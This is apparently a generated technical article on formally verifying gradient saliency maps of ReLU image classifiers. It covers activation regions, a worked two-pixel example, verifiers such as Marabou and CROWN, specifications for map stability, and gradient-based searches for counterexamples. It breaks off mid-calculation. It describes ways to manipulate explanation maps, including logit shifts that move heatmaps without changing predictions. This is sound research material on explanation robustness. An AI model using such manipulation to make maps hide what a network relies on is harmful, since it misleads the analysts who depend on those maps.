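# Formal verification of vanilla gradient saliency maps

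## The gradient saliency map and the meaning of a proof about a network

A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel of an image, how fast an image classifier's score for one chosen class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The classifier here is a trained neural network that computes a score for every class it can assign. Analysts compare the map with the image to see which parts matter most to the prediction. The plain derivative is called the "vanilla" gradient to distinguish it from later methods that average the gradient over noisy copies of the image or add it up along a path from a blank image to the original.

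Engineers developed formal verification for software and hardware, where a test can only show that a system behaves well on the cases somebody tried. A verifier takes a property and a range of cases, often an infinite one, and tries to return either a proof that the property holds in every case or a case in which it fails. Over the past decade, researchers have built verifiers for neural networks, but most of this work concerns the network's output. A saliency map consists of derivatives, and in most modern networks these jump as the image changes, while the output changes gradually.

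### From a score to a map

Researchers were using derivatives to explain single predictions before the boom in deep learning. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) differentiated the probability that a classifier assigns to a class with respect to the input features, at the data point being explained. They called the result an explanation vector. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and the entry's absolute value gives the strength of the influence. They applied the method to flower measurements, handwritten digits and chemical compounds that may cause mutations. For the compounds, the vectors agreed with what toxicologists already knew about harmful groups of atoms.

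Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the derivative to a large image classifier, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started with a score that is linear in the image, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight in w measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near a particular image I0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a function of the same form, where w is the derivative ∂S/∂I at I0. Back-propagation, which also supplies derivatives during training, computes w in a single pass. The saliency map takes the absolute value of each entry in w and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel.

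This recipe leaves open which number to differentiate. Simonyan and colleagues used the unnormalised class score, or logit, which the last layer produces before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Baehrens and colleagues used a probability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, accept either in their definition, and other work differentiates the difference of two logits or the training loss. The choice has consequences. Write S_c for the logit of class c and P_c for its softmax probability. Then

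∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. The probability map therefore mixes in the gradients of every other class, and a pixel that raises all the logits equally is bright in the logit map and black in the probability map. With two classes, A and B, the formula shrinks to P_A · P_B · ∇(S_A − S_B). That is a multiple of the gradient of the logit difference, so both maps rank the pixels in the same order. The gradient of the loss −log P_c is also just a multiple of ∇P_c. But in a network with a thousand classes, somebody who has proved a fact about the logit map has not thereby proved it about the probability map.

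Readers of a map look mostly at its brightest pixels, and any exact statement about those pixels needs a rule for choosing them. The rule can select either the k pixels with the largest absolute values or all pixels above a threshold. Simonyan and colleagues used thresholds to locate objects with their maps. They took pixels above the map's 95% quantile as a first guess at the object and pixels below the 30% quantile as a first guess at the background, then used a colour-based segmentation method to fill in the rest. Their localisation error was 46.4% in a 2013 competition whose winner had 29.9%, though the winner, unlike their network, had learned from the positions of objects as well as their names. A quantile threshold is a top-k rule because it always marks the same share of the image, whereas a fixed threshold can mark every pixel or none.

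### The gradient of a ReLU network

The arithmetic of the map is simplest for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, and these are also the networks that verifiers handle best. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. With two hidden layers, the computation from the image x to the score s runs as follows:

u1 = W1·x + b1, z1 = ReLU(u1)

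u2 = W2·z1 + b2, z2 = ReLU(u2)

s = w·z2 + b

The matrices W1 and W2 and the row vector w contain the learned weights, and b1, b2 and b are learned constants. A convolution is a linear operation, so a convolutional layer can be written the same way, using a large matrix of mostly zeros.

To differentiate s, apply the chain rule from the last line upwards. Each linear step contributes its matrix. Each ReLU contributes its slope, which is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where its input is negative; Simonyan and colleagues state this as the rule that back-propagation multiplies the incoming derivative by an indicator of a positive input. Collect the slopes of the first layer on the diagonal of a matrix D1, with zeros elsewhere, and those of the second layer in D2. The gradient is then

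∇s = w·D2·W2·D1·W1,

and a deeper network simply has more factors of the same kind.

The image x affects this product only through D1 and D2, which record which units are on. The list of these on/off states is the image's activation pattern, and the set of all images that share a pattern is an activation region. All images in a region have the same gradient and therefore the same saliency map, however different they look. Inside a region, every ReLU acts as a fixed linear function (the identity or zero), so each unit's input is linear in x and the condition "this unit is on" is a linear inequality. The region is therefore convex with flat sides. A network with n hidden units has at most 2^n patterns, or about 10^90 for 300 units, though many of these never occur for any image.

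All of this holds for a logit or a difference of logits. The gradient of a softmax probability still varies inside a region, because it contains the factors P_k, which vary there.

On the flat border between two regions, some unit's input is exactly zero. When the image crosses the border, one diagonal entry switches between 0 and 1, and the gradient jumps by a fixed amount. The score doesn't jump, because a ReLU's output is zero on the border from either side. Wang and colleagues write that the direction of the gradient in a ReLU network usually stays consistent only in a very small neighbourhood of the image, and they give this as the reason tiny changes to an image can rearrange its map.

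On the border, where a unit's input is exactly zero, the derivative generally does not exist, because the ReLU's slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Software still returns a number, which depends on a convention. In Simonyan and colleagues' rule, the indicator is 0 at zero input, so the unit counts as off. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define a unit as active when its values before and after the ReLU are equal, so a unit at zero counts as on. The score is the same under either convention. But anyone proving a claim about the map for every image in a set has to choose one, because the set may well contain border points.

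### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to work through by hand shows all of this behaviour. Its images have two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and its score is

s = ReLU(2x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

It predicts class A when s is above 0 and class B otherwise, so s plays the part of a difference of two logits. In matrix form, W1 has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), and w is (1, −2). The two hidden units give four activation patterns:

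| First unit, second unit | Where in the square | Score s | Gradient | Larger entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | x2 > 2x1, x1 + x2 < 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | neither |
| on, off | x2 < 2x1, x1 + x2 < 1 | 2x1 − x2 | (2, −1) | pixel 1 |
| off, on | x2 > 2x1, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − 2x1 − 2x2 | (−2, −2) | tie |
| on, on | x2 < 2x1, x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − 3x2 | (0, −3) | pixel 2 |

For the image x = (0.6, 0.2), the first unit receives 2·0.6 − 0.2 = 1 and is on. The second receives 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2 and is off. The score is 1, so the prediction is A. The matrix D1 has the diagonal (1, 0), so w·D1 is (1, 0), and multiplying by W1 gives the gradient (2, −1). The map takes absolute values and is therefore (2, 1). With k = 1, the highlighted set contains only pixel 1.

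The gradient predicts small changes correctly. It predicts that raising x1 by 0.05 will raise the score by 0.1, to 1.1, which is the true score at (0.65, 0.2). If x1 is raised all the way to 1, it predicts a score of 1.8, but the true score is 1.4. The error arises because the image has crossed the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the second unit switches on and adds −2·(1, 1) to the gradient. Beyond that line the gradient is (0, −3), so the highlighted pixel changes from pixel 1 to pixel 2. At a border point such as (0.7, 0.3), the map depends on the convention for a unit at zero. It is (2, 1) if the unit counts as off and (0, 3) if it counts as on.

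The first row of the table is an example of a problem that Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed in their own method. Where the classifier's probability peaks, its gradient is zero, and so is the explanation vector. They suggested using second derivatives there, but conceded that the method gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat. Using second derivatives never helps in a ReLU network, because the score is linear inside each region and its second derivative there is zero. An image in the "off, off" region has an all-black map, so a top-1 rule must either pick a pixel arbitrarily or pick none.

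### What a verifier proves

A property of a network has two parts. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use the standard names: the precondition fixes the set of inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true for each of them. The most common property in the field is local robustness, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write as a condition on every input x′ within a distance ε of a given input x: the class with the highest score at x′ must be the correct class of x. Around the image (0.6, 0.2), with no pixel moving by more than 0.15, the claim for the two-pixel network is

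for all x with 0.45 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.75 and 0.05 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.35: s(x) > 0.

Testing would sample images from this square and check the sign of s for each. No number of samples can prove the claim, because the square contains infinitely many images. Rounding to the discrete brightness levels of real images still leaves too many to check. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image may stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3^784 variants, roughly 10^374.

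The claim is false exactly when some x in the region has s(x) ≤ 0, so a verifier searches for such an x and proves the claim by showing that none exists. In the annual competition for these tools, each specification likewise describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the square above, the first unit is always on, because it could be off only if x2 were at least 2·0.45 = 0.9, which is outside the square. This leaves two of the four patterns to check. In the pattern "on, off" the score is 2x1 − x2, which is at least 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. In the pattern "on, on" it is 2 − 3x2, which is at least 0.95. The score is therefore positive throughout the square, so no counterexample exists and the prediction is always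 A.

A verifier is sound if every proof it returns is correct, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a true counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Singh and colleagues note that the robustness question for feedforward ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known complete method grows extremely fast with network size. In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit and count the timeouts. The competition penalizes errors heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", but deducting 150 for a wrong answer. Some methods for large networks offer what Huang and colleagues class as a statistical guarantee, which is a claim with a stated error tolerance instead of a full proof.

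Even a sound proof usually assumes real-number arithmetic, while the network in use runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. To settle the resulting disputes, the organisers of the 2026 competition ran each reported counterexample through one fixed version of a reference program and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output then missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer did not count as evidence against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that validity in such borderline cases depends on the implementation. This problem probably affects saliency maps more than labels, because a rounding error near a border between regions can switch a ReLU, which barely changes the score but changes the gradient by the full difference between the two regions.

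### Constraint solvers and bound propagation

Marabou is the best-known constraint-solving verifier. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a program that decides whether a set of linear and non-linear constraints has a solution. The network's weights become linear equations between variables, the negated property becomes further inequalities, and each ReLU becomes a constraint with two cases, on and off. Once the cases are fixed, only linear constraints remain, which the simplex method from linear programming can decide. Marabou splits a ReLU into its cases, derives whatever it can, and backtracks when a branch has no solution, much as the four-pattern argument above did. This procedure is sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints. Marabou can also write out a certificate that a separate checker confirms line by line; on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance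 benchmarks, it produced certificates for 113 of 180 problems. The number of cases can make the procedure slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, could need several hours for one input of a network with 300 neurons. Marabou has become much faster since, but the number of cases can still make it slow in the worst case.

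Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN, is a form of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each quantity in the network, layer by layer, without enumerating cases. It needs limits l and u on the input of each ReLU. If both are positive or both negative, the unit is always on or always off, and CROWN treats it exactly. If l is negative and u positive, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, the upper of which rises from 0 at input l to u at input u. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers gives a linear function of the image that never exceeds the true score in the region and whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. If that minimum is positive, the score is positive throughout the region. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

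The two-pixel network shows how bound propagation trades precision for speed. On the square of radius 0.15, the first unit is always on, while the second has an input between −0.5 and 0.1. The upper line for the second unit is (x1 + x2 − 0.5)/6, and subtracting twice this from 2x1 − x2 gives a linear lower bound on the score whose minimum over the square is 0.45. The true minimum is 0.55, so the bound is loose but good enough to prove the label. When the radius is widened to 0.3, with x2 cut off at 0, the true minimum is 0.1 and the prediction is still A everywhere, but the bound drops to about −0.26. Bound propagation, which is sound but incomplete, must therefore return "unknown" when used on its own.

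Splitting fixes this by treating the second unit's two states as separate cases. The score is at least 0.1 when the unit is off and at least 0.5 when it is on, which together prove the claim. The tool α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's bounds with splitting, runs on graphics processors and tunes the slopes of the lines as it runs. It placed first among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. Marabou, which placed second in 2023, did not enter. The families now overlap anyway, since Marabou by default runs a CROWN-type analysis at every step of its search to discard cases before they reach the solver.

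### The label and the map

Everything proved so far about the two-pixel network concerns the predicted label. The image (0.72, 0.32) lies inside the square of radius 0.15, and its score is 1.04, slightly higher than the original image's. Both of its units are on. Its map is (0, 3), so pixel 1, which the original map highlighted, has no influence. The proof of the label correctly covers this image, but it doesn't show that the highlighted pixel has changed from pixel 1 to pixel 2. Around (0.6, 0.2), the label is safe for every radius below 1/3, while the highlighted pixel is safe only for radii below 0.1.

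Singh and colleagues point out that proving a property of a function's derivative requires analysing the derivative itself, not just the function's output. For a saliency map, the verifier has to analyse both the forward pass, which determines which units are on, and the backward pass, which multiplies the weight matrices by those on/off states. The two passes depend on each other through every ReLU, and products of uncertain factors are harder to analyse than the sums that verifiers of labels mostly deal with. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that a program for derivatives can contain two to five times as many non-linear operations as the program it differentiates. The usual specification format constrains only the inputs and outputs of a computation. The gradient of an ordinary classifier is neither, so it has to be added, either as extra constraints for a solver or by carrying intervals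 through the backward pass.

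## Writing down what the map must or must not show

Before adding the gradient to a verifier's constraints, someone has to specify what the gradient must satisfy. They choose the score to differentiate, the images the claim covers, the feature of the map to constrain and, usually, a threshold. The resulting specification has the form "for all x in the region R, the map at x has this property". Below, s is the score, g(x) = ∇s(x) is its gradient, g_i(x) is the gradient's entry for pixel i, and H(x) is the highlighted set.

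### The score

Many saliency maps differentiate a single logit. This is a poor basis for a proof, because the gradient of one logit can change completely while the network's predictions stay the same. Take any function h(x) of the image and add it to every logit, so that S̃_c(x) = S_c(x) + h(x). The softmax probability of class c is then

e^(S_c + h) / Σ_k e^(S_k + h) = (e^h · e^(S_c)) / (e^h · Σ_k e^(S_k)) = P_c,

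so the altered network gives every image the same probabilities as before. The gradient of the logit, however, becomes

∇S̃_c = ∇S_c + ∇h,

and nothing restricts h. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this derivation that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

Suppose the two-pixel network uses s as the logit of class A and 0 as the logit of class B. Adding 5x2 to both logits doesn't change the class probabilities. But at (0.6, 0.2) the gradient of A's logit changes from (2, −1) to (2, 4), so the map highlights pixel 2 instead of pixel 1. A sound verifier could prove that pixel 1 is always highlighted near this image in the original network and that pixel 2 always is in the altered one, even though the two networks make identical predictions.

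Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied such a shift to VGG19, a widely used image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations in the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which is related to the vanilla gradient but differentiates with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The logit heatmaps moved to the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The probability heatmaps did not change. Further training would not undo the shift, because the loss does not depend on h. The problem does not require an attacker, because two training runs could produce networks with equal outputs near an image and very different logit gradients there, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution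 Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out.

The difference of two logits does not have this flaw, because h cancels:

∇(S̃_a − S̃_b) = ∇S_a + ∇h − ∇S_b − ∇h = ∇(S_a − S_b).

The writer has to name the rival class b, so covering every rival in a network with 1,000 classes takes 999 claims. A claim about the runner-up alone does not cover the other 998.

The shift also leaves probabilities and losses unchanged, but their gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident. With two classes and a logit difference of 10, the factor P_A · P_B that multiplies the gradient is about 0.000045. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise can easily dominate the loss gradient then. They also add a ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss, which changes its value by at most ε but can change its gradient by any amount if the frequency m is high enough. The same trick would work on a logit difference. A proof about a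 gradient therefore holds for one exact network and does not carry over to another whose outputs are very close.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) points out that authors often don't state which score they use, and reports that the performance of gradient-based methods fluctuates significantly between logits and probabilities. Logit maps of ordinary networks tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because the logits also encode a rough model of what images of each class look like, and their experiments on small photographs support this. If they are right, a proof about a logit map may concern what is typical of a class more than what separates it from the others.

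### The input region

The simplest region is a box in which every pixel may move by up to ε. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses boxes and places no condition on the label. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the Euclidean length of the change and considers only images that keep the original label. The label condition matters when the region crosses a decision boundary. For example, a box of radius 0.4 around (0.6, 0.2) includes images of class B, and someone who reads the map as an explanation of "A" probably doesn't care what it shows for those images. The cleanest solution is to prove first that the label is constant on the region, then prove the claim about the map without a label condition.

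A network can give two similar inputs the same label but compute it differently. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a small network in which slightly changed inputs kept their label while their internal representations moved far towards those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour does. A counterexample to a stability claim may therefore reflect a real change in the computation, which the map should show.

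A region can also be defined by changes that happen to real photographs. *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* (Munakata, Urban and colleagues, 2022) describes a change by a few parameters θ, such as the amount of darkening, the opacity of a patch or the length of a shift. Darkening by β replaces each pixel x_i by max(0, x_i − β), so the region is a range of β, and the images in it form a curve instead of a box. A box wide enough to contain a strongly darkened image would also contain many images that no camera would produce. Another option is to let only some pixels vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition of stability in which only unimportant features of the input change. For a photograph, this could mean that the background varies while the object stays fixed.

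### Claims about the highlighted pixels

A common worry is that a network recognises an object by its background; Munakata and colleagues mention a classifier of huskies and wolves. Let O be the object mask, meaning the set of pixels that belong to the object. Containment is the claim

for all x in R: H(x) ⊆ O,

or, in words, no image in the region has a highlighted pixel outside the object. If the map highlights every pixel above a threshold t, containment means that |g_j(x)| ≤ t for every pixel j outside O. If it highlights the top k, the k-th largest absolute value inside O must exceed the largest one outside. With O containing only pixel 1 and k = 1, the two-pixel network satisfies containment within 0.05 of (0.6, 0.2) but not within 0.15, where (0.72, 0.32) is a counterexample.

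The mask is an assumption about what the network ought to use. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) made this assumption as safe as they could by asking a network questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface. They still found no unique mask for questions involving several objects, so they built four, ranging from the objects the question singles out to every object in the scene. The assumption is less safe for photographs. Arras and colleagues recall that classifiers have labelled an empty green hillside a herd of sheep and have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Classifiers sometimes have good reason to use context, so a failed containment claim is not necessarily a bug. If the region includes translations, the mask also has to move with the object.

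A looser claim limits the background's share of the map:

for all x in R: Σ_{j outside O} |g_j(x)| ≤ τ · Σ_i |g_i(x)|.

The left-hand sum runs over the background and the right-hand sum over the whole image, so with τ = 0.2 the background may hold at most a fifth of the total. Arras and colleagues measure the share inside the mask and call it relevance mass accuracy. A map can exceed the background limit even when its highlighted set lies entirely on the object. If an object covers 5,000 pixels with an absolute gradient of 1 and its background covers 45,000 pixels with 0.2, the top 1,000 pixels all lie on the object, but the background holds 64% of the total. In a colour image, the result also depends on the rule for merging each pixel's three derivatives. A pixel with derivatives 1, −1 and 0 counts as 1 under Simonyan and colleagues' rule of taking the largest absolute value, but as 0 if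 one adds the derivatives before taking the absolute value. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on this step and tried ten rules.

Neither claim compares the map with an earlier one. Top-k stability does, using the map at the original image x0:

for all x in R: H_k(x) = H_k(x0).

Top-k stability means that every pixel i in the original top k still has a larger absolute gradient than every pixel j outside it, or |g_i(x)| > |g_j(x)|. Chen and colleagues also work with the gap between the two entries, but they use signed values. An image of n pixels has k(n − k) such pairs, or 36,700 for the top 50 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. If the original map satisfies containment, top-k stability extends containment to the whole region.

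Exact equality is a strict requirement. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that the usual measure, the fraction of the top k pixels that two maps share, penalises highlighted pixels that have moved by only one or two positions. They count a pixel as kept if it lands within w positions of an original one. For maps that integrate the gradient along a path, setting w = 1 raised the agreement after an attack from about 40% to above 90% on two sets of small grey images. The corresponding specification is that at least a fraction q of the new top k lies within w positions of the old top k. With w = 2, however, the windows around 1,000 pixels can cover up to 25,000 pixels, about half of a 224-by-224 image, in which case the specification rules out little.

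Some recent work also uses "stability" differently. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if adding a few features to it leaves the predicted label unchanged, so the guarantee is about the label. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is closer to the sense used here because it certifies that a map stays the same within a given Euclidean distance.

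The last claim of this kind concerns the sign of a single entry, which the absolute values in the displayed map hide:

for all x in R: g_i(x) ≥ 0.

If R is a box, this means that brightening pixel i never lowers the score anywhere in it, so the claim is directly about the network's output. Researchers already verify this property, which they call monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) verifies it both at single data points and over the whole domain, using an exact optimisation method. In the two-pixel network, the gradient at pixel 2 is −1, −3, −2 or 0, so brightening pixel 2 never raises the score of any image. The gradient at pixel 1 is never negative within 0.15 of (0.6, 0.2), but it is −2 in the "off, on" region.

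### Limits on how far the map may move

Instead of ranking pixels, a specification can limit how much each entry varies. Wicker and colleagues call an explanation input-robust if

max_{x in R} g_i(x) − min_{x in R} g_i(x) ≤ δ_i for every pixel i.

The saliency map is the gradient of a loss whose form is left open so that it can stand for any class score. Within 0.15 of (0.6, 0.2), the gradient's first entry ranges from 0 to 2 and its second from −3 to −1, so the claim holds only if both δ_1 and δ_2 are at least 2. Within 0.05 of the same point, the gradient is constant, so the claim holds even for δ = 0.

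The counterpart for changed weights keeps the image fixed and lets the network vary. An explanation is model-robust if each entry varies by at most δ_i when every weight w can range from w − γ|w| to w + γ|w|. This definition is motivated by the risk that someone could alter a network so that it still predicts well but its maps hide, for example, a reliance on gender. At (0.6, 0.2), changing all weights and biases of the two-pixel network by up to 10% does not switch either unit on or off. The first entry of the gradient can then range from 1.62 to 2.42 and the second from −1.21 to −0.81, so the network is model-robust for δ = (0.8, 0.4) and pixel 1 still ranks first. However, the definition does not cover new connections of the kind that Lerma and Lucas added, because a weight of zero remains zero under any percentage change.

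Both definitions limit the entries one by one. To compare whole maps, Wicker and colleagues use a distance d, usually the mean squared error, and distinguish two kinds of attack. An untargeted attacker wants any large change, and a proof against it has the form

for all x in R: d(g(x), g(x0)) ≤ τ.

A targeted attacker wants a particular misleading map v, and the proof must show

for all x in R: d(g(x), v) > τ.

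For handwritten digits, the targets were twenty maps with a bright 5-by-5 block near a corner. For data on loan applicants, an attack counted as successful if it brought gender into the top five features. A targeted guarantee allows the map to change completely as long as it avoids the target v, so it is useful only if the writer of the specification can list the bad maps in advance.

An untargeted claim of this form assumes that the map should stay where it is, which is wrong if the object moves. Munakata and colleagues therefore compare the map with the one they expect after the change. Write p(θ, x) for the changed image, m_j(x) for the map of class j and p̃(θ, m_j(x)) for the expected map. Under a brightness change the expected map is the original one, and under a translation it is the original map shifted by the same distance. They define the attention inconsistency as

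ai(x; θ) = Σ_j dist(m_j(p(θ, x)), p̃(θ, m_j(x))),

where the sum runs over all classes, and a set of parameters satisfies attention robustness if ai(x; θ) ≤ δ for every θ in it. The map may be the raw gradient, its absolute value or an average over 3-by-3 blocks. Since the sum includes classes that the network never comes close to predicting, one of these can break the claim on its own. And since the maps come from single logits, the shift h can change the inconsistency without changing any prediction.

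Distances between whole maps also have the weakness that a small distance does not mean the same pixels stand out. If the two highest values in a map are 2.0 and 1.9, swapping them moves the map by a Euclidean distance of 0.14 and changes the top pixel. Doubling the highest value moves the map by 2 but leaves the ranking unchanged. Chen and colleagues show this for a real image with two perturbed maps. The one closer to the original map shared 36% of its top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%.

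Comparing the limits with the gaps in the original map gives a usable rule. If the map at x0 is input-robust, entry i stays within δ_i of its original value, so pixel i cannot fall below pixel j as long as

|g_i(x0)| − |g_j(x0)| > δ_i + δ_j.

If this holds for every pixel i in the top k and every pixel j outside it, a limit on the entries proves top-k stability. When the k-th and next pixels have nearly equal values in the map, no practical δ will be small enough, and choosing a different k may help more than a better verifier.

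### Specifications that hold for the wrong reason

A specification can be true but worthless, and hardware engineers have known one version of this problem for decades. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is vacuously true of any system that never produces a request. The paper quotes IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

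A claim about saliency maps that contains an "if" can be true simply because no input satisfies the premise. The two-pixel network's score never exceeds 2, so the claim "if the score is above 2, the map highlights pixel 1" is true, and so is the same claim about pixel 2. This risk is greatest for saliency-robustness, whose premise is that the input produces a certain map, because there may be no such input. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe a simple test, which is to replace the conclusion with "false" and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, no input in the region satisfies the premise. Equivalently, the writer can ask the solver for an image in the region that does.

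Thresholds are harder to test, since nothing in the mathematics fixes them. Wicker and colleagues set theirs for digits "based on visual inspection", and Munakata and colleagues, who used δ = 3.0, admit that there are no clear criteria. Small calculations show how much can slip through:

- Wicker and colleagues' targeted threshold for digits is a mean squared error of 0.04. Unless one rescales the maps first, a blank map has an error of 25/784, or about 0.032, from a target with 25 ones, and so counts as a successful attack. A map with 25 threes in exactly the right corner has an error of about 0.13 and counts as a failed one.
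- Their untargeted test for digits divides the length of the worst-case map by that of the original and compares the ratio with 2.0. In the two-pixel network, going from (2, −1) to (0, −3) gives a ratio of 1.34. It passes, although the highlighted pixel has changed.
- Munakata and colleagues' distance between these two maps is 2.83, just under their threshold of 3.0.

These examples show that a threshold is meaningless without the scale of the gradient, which differs between networks. For instance, multiplying all logits by 10 leaves every label unchanged but multiplies every logit-map distance by 10. The examples are not a criticism of the experiments, because the thresholds were not chosen for a two-pixel network.

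Normalising is the obvious remedy, but it creates new problems. Agarwal and colleagues start from a ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, the largest change in the map divided by the change in the input. On a finite sample of images, this ratio gives a sensible number. Over a whole region of a ReLU network, it is infinite if the region contains a border where the gradient jumps, because two images on either side can be arbitrarily close. Agarwal and colleagues' own version divides each entry's change by the original entry. They use a small constant to prevent division by zero for the input change, but not for the map. The relative change of the first entry is therefore undefined for an image with the map (0, −3), and for a nearly black pixel the relative change is enormous. A verifier also cannot give a finite bound on a quotient if the denominator's range includes zero,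 which is why the formula for the background share above has the total on the right-hand side instead of dividing by it.

Multiplying out the share formula removes the division, but blank maps then satisfy it, because it becomes 0 ≤ 0 when every entry is zero. A blank map also highlights nothing above a positive threshold, never has the wrong sign and does not vary. Threshold containment, the background share, the sign claim and input-robustness therefore all hold in the "off, off" region of the two-pixel network, for any mask and any pixel, but an analyst learns nothing from them. Arras and colleagues discarded the blank Grad-CAM maps in their benchmark, but that isn't possible when a claim must cover every image in a region.

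Replacing ≤ with < in the background-share requirement excludes maps that are exactly zero, because 0 < 0 is false. Excluding nearly blank maps requires an explicit floor, such as Σ_i |g_i(x)| ≥ m for all x in R. The threshold m also has to be justified. The floor should be a separate requirement, because if it were a precondition of the original claim, the claim would be vacuous on the regions where the map is blank.

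## Searching for an input that breaks the property

Disproving a false specification usually takes much less computation than proving a true one, because one counterexample is enough and checking a candidate takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. It therefore makes sense to search for a violation before starting a verifier. The search also shows which regions are worth trying to verify. If it finds a violation at a distance of 0.1, the property is false for any radius of 0.1 or more.

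As with any other test, a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the property holds. Researchers call these searches attacks because they imagine someone deliberately altering an image to mislead whoever reads the saliency map. The same methods work when an engineer only wants to test whether the property holds.

### The search as an optimisation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, look for the change δ to an image x that does the following:

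maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and the same predicted label at x + δ.

I is the map of absolute gradients, normalized to sum to 1, and D measures how much two maps differ. In their "top-k" attack, D grows as the k pixels that were originally brightest lose their share of the map. The "mass-center" attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position, and the "targeted" attack increases the share of a region the attacker chooses. The top-k attack is suited to testing a claim of top-k stability, and the targeted attack to testing containment, with the background as the chosen region.

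The search takes 300 steps. At each step it differentiates D with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases D, and pulls any pixel that has left the box back into it. It returns the image with the largest D among the visited images that kept the label. A large D does not guarantee a violation, so the engineer still has to check that image against the exact specification.

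Random sampling is a poor substitute for directed search in high dimensions. Suppose a ReLU's input is a sum of n pixel values with weights of 1 or −1. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by nε, while moving each pixel up or down by ε at random typically changes it by about √n·ε. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so the directed change is almost 400 times larger. Ghorbani and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why their attacks work, and found the small images in CIFAR-10 harder to attack than large photographs.

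### Searching on a softplus copy

The method has trouble with a ReLU network because the derivative of D is zero at almost every image. D depends on the altered image only through its map, and the map is constant inside each activation region. In the two-pixel network, pixel 1 has two thirds of the map at (0.6, 0.2) and at every other image in the same region. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.2) therefore stays there for all 300 steps and finds no violation, although the square of radius 0.15 contains infinitely many.

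The usual remedy is to search on a copy of the network that has the same weights but replaces each ReLU by the smooth function

softplus_β(u) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βu)).

Its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−βu)), rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, and a larger β makes the rise steeper. The copy's map therefore changes a little with every small change to the image, and the search can follow that change. One must then test the resulting image on the original ReLU network.

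Take β = 10 and start at (0.6, 0.2), where the two units have inputs 1 and −0.2. Their slopes in the copy are about 1.00 and 0.12, so the copy's gradient is

1.00·(2, −1) − 2·0.12·(1, 1) ≈ (1.76, −1.24).

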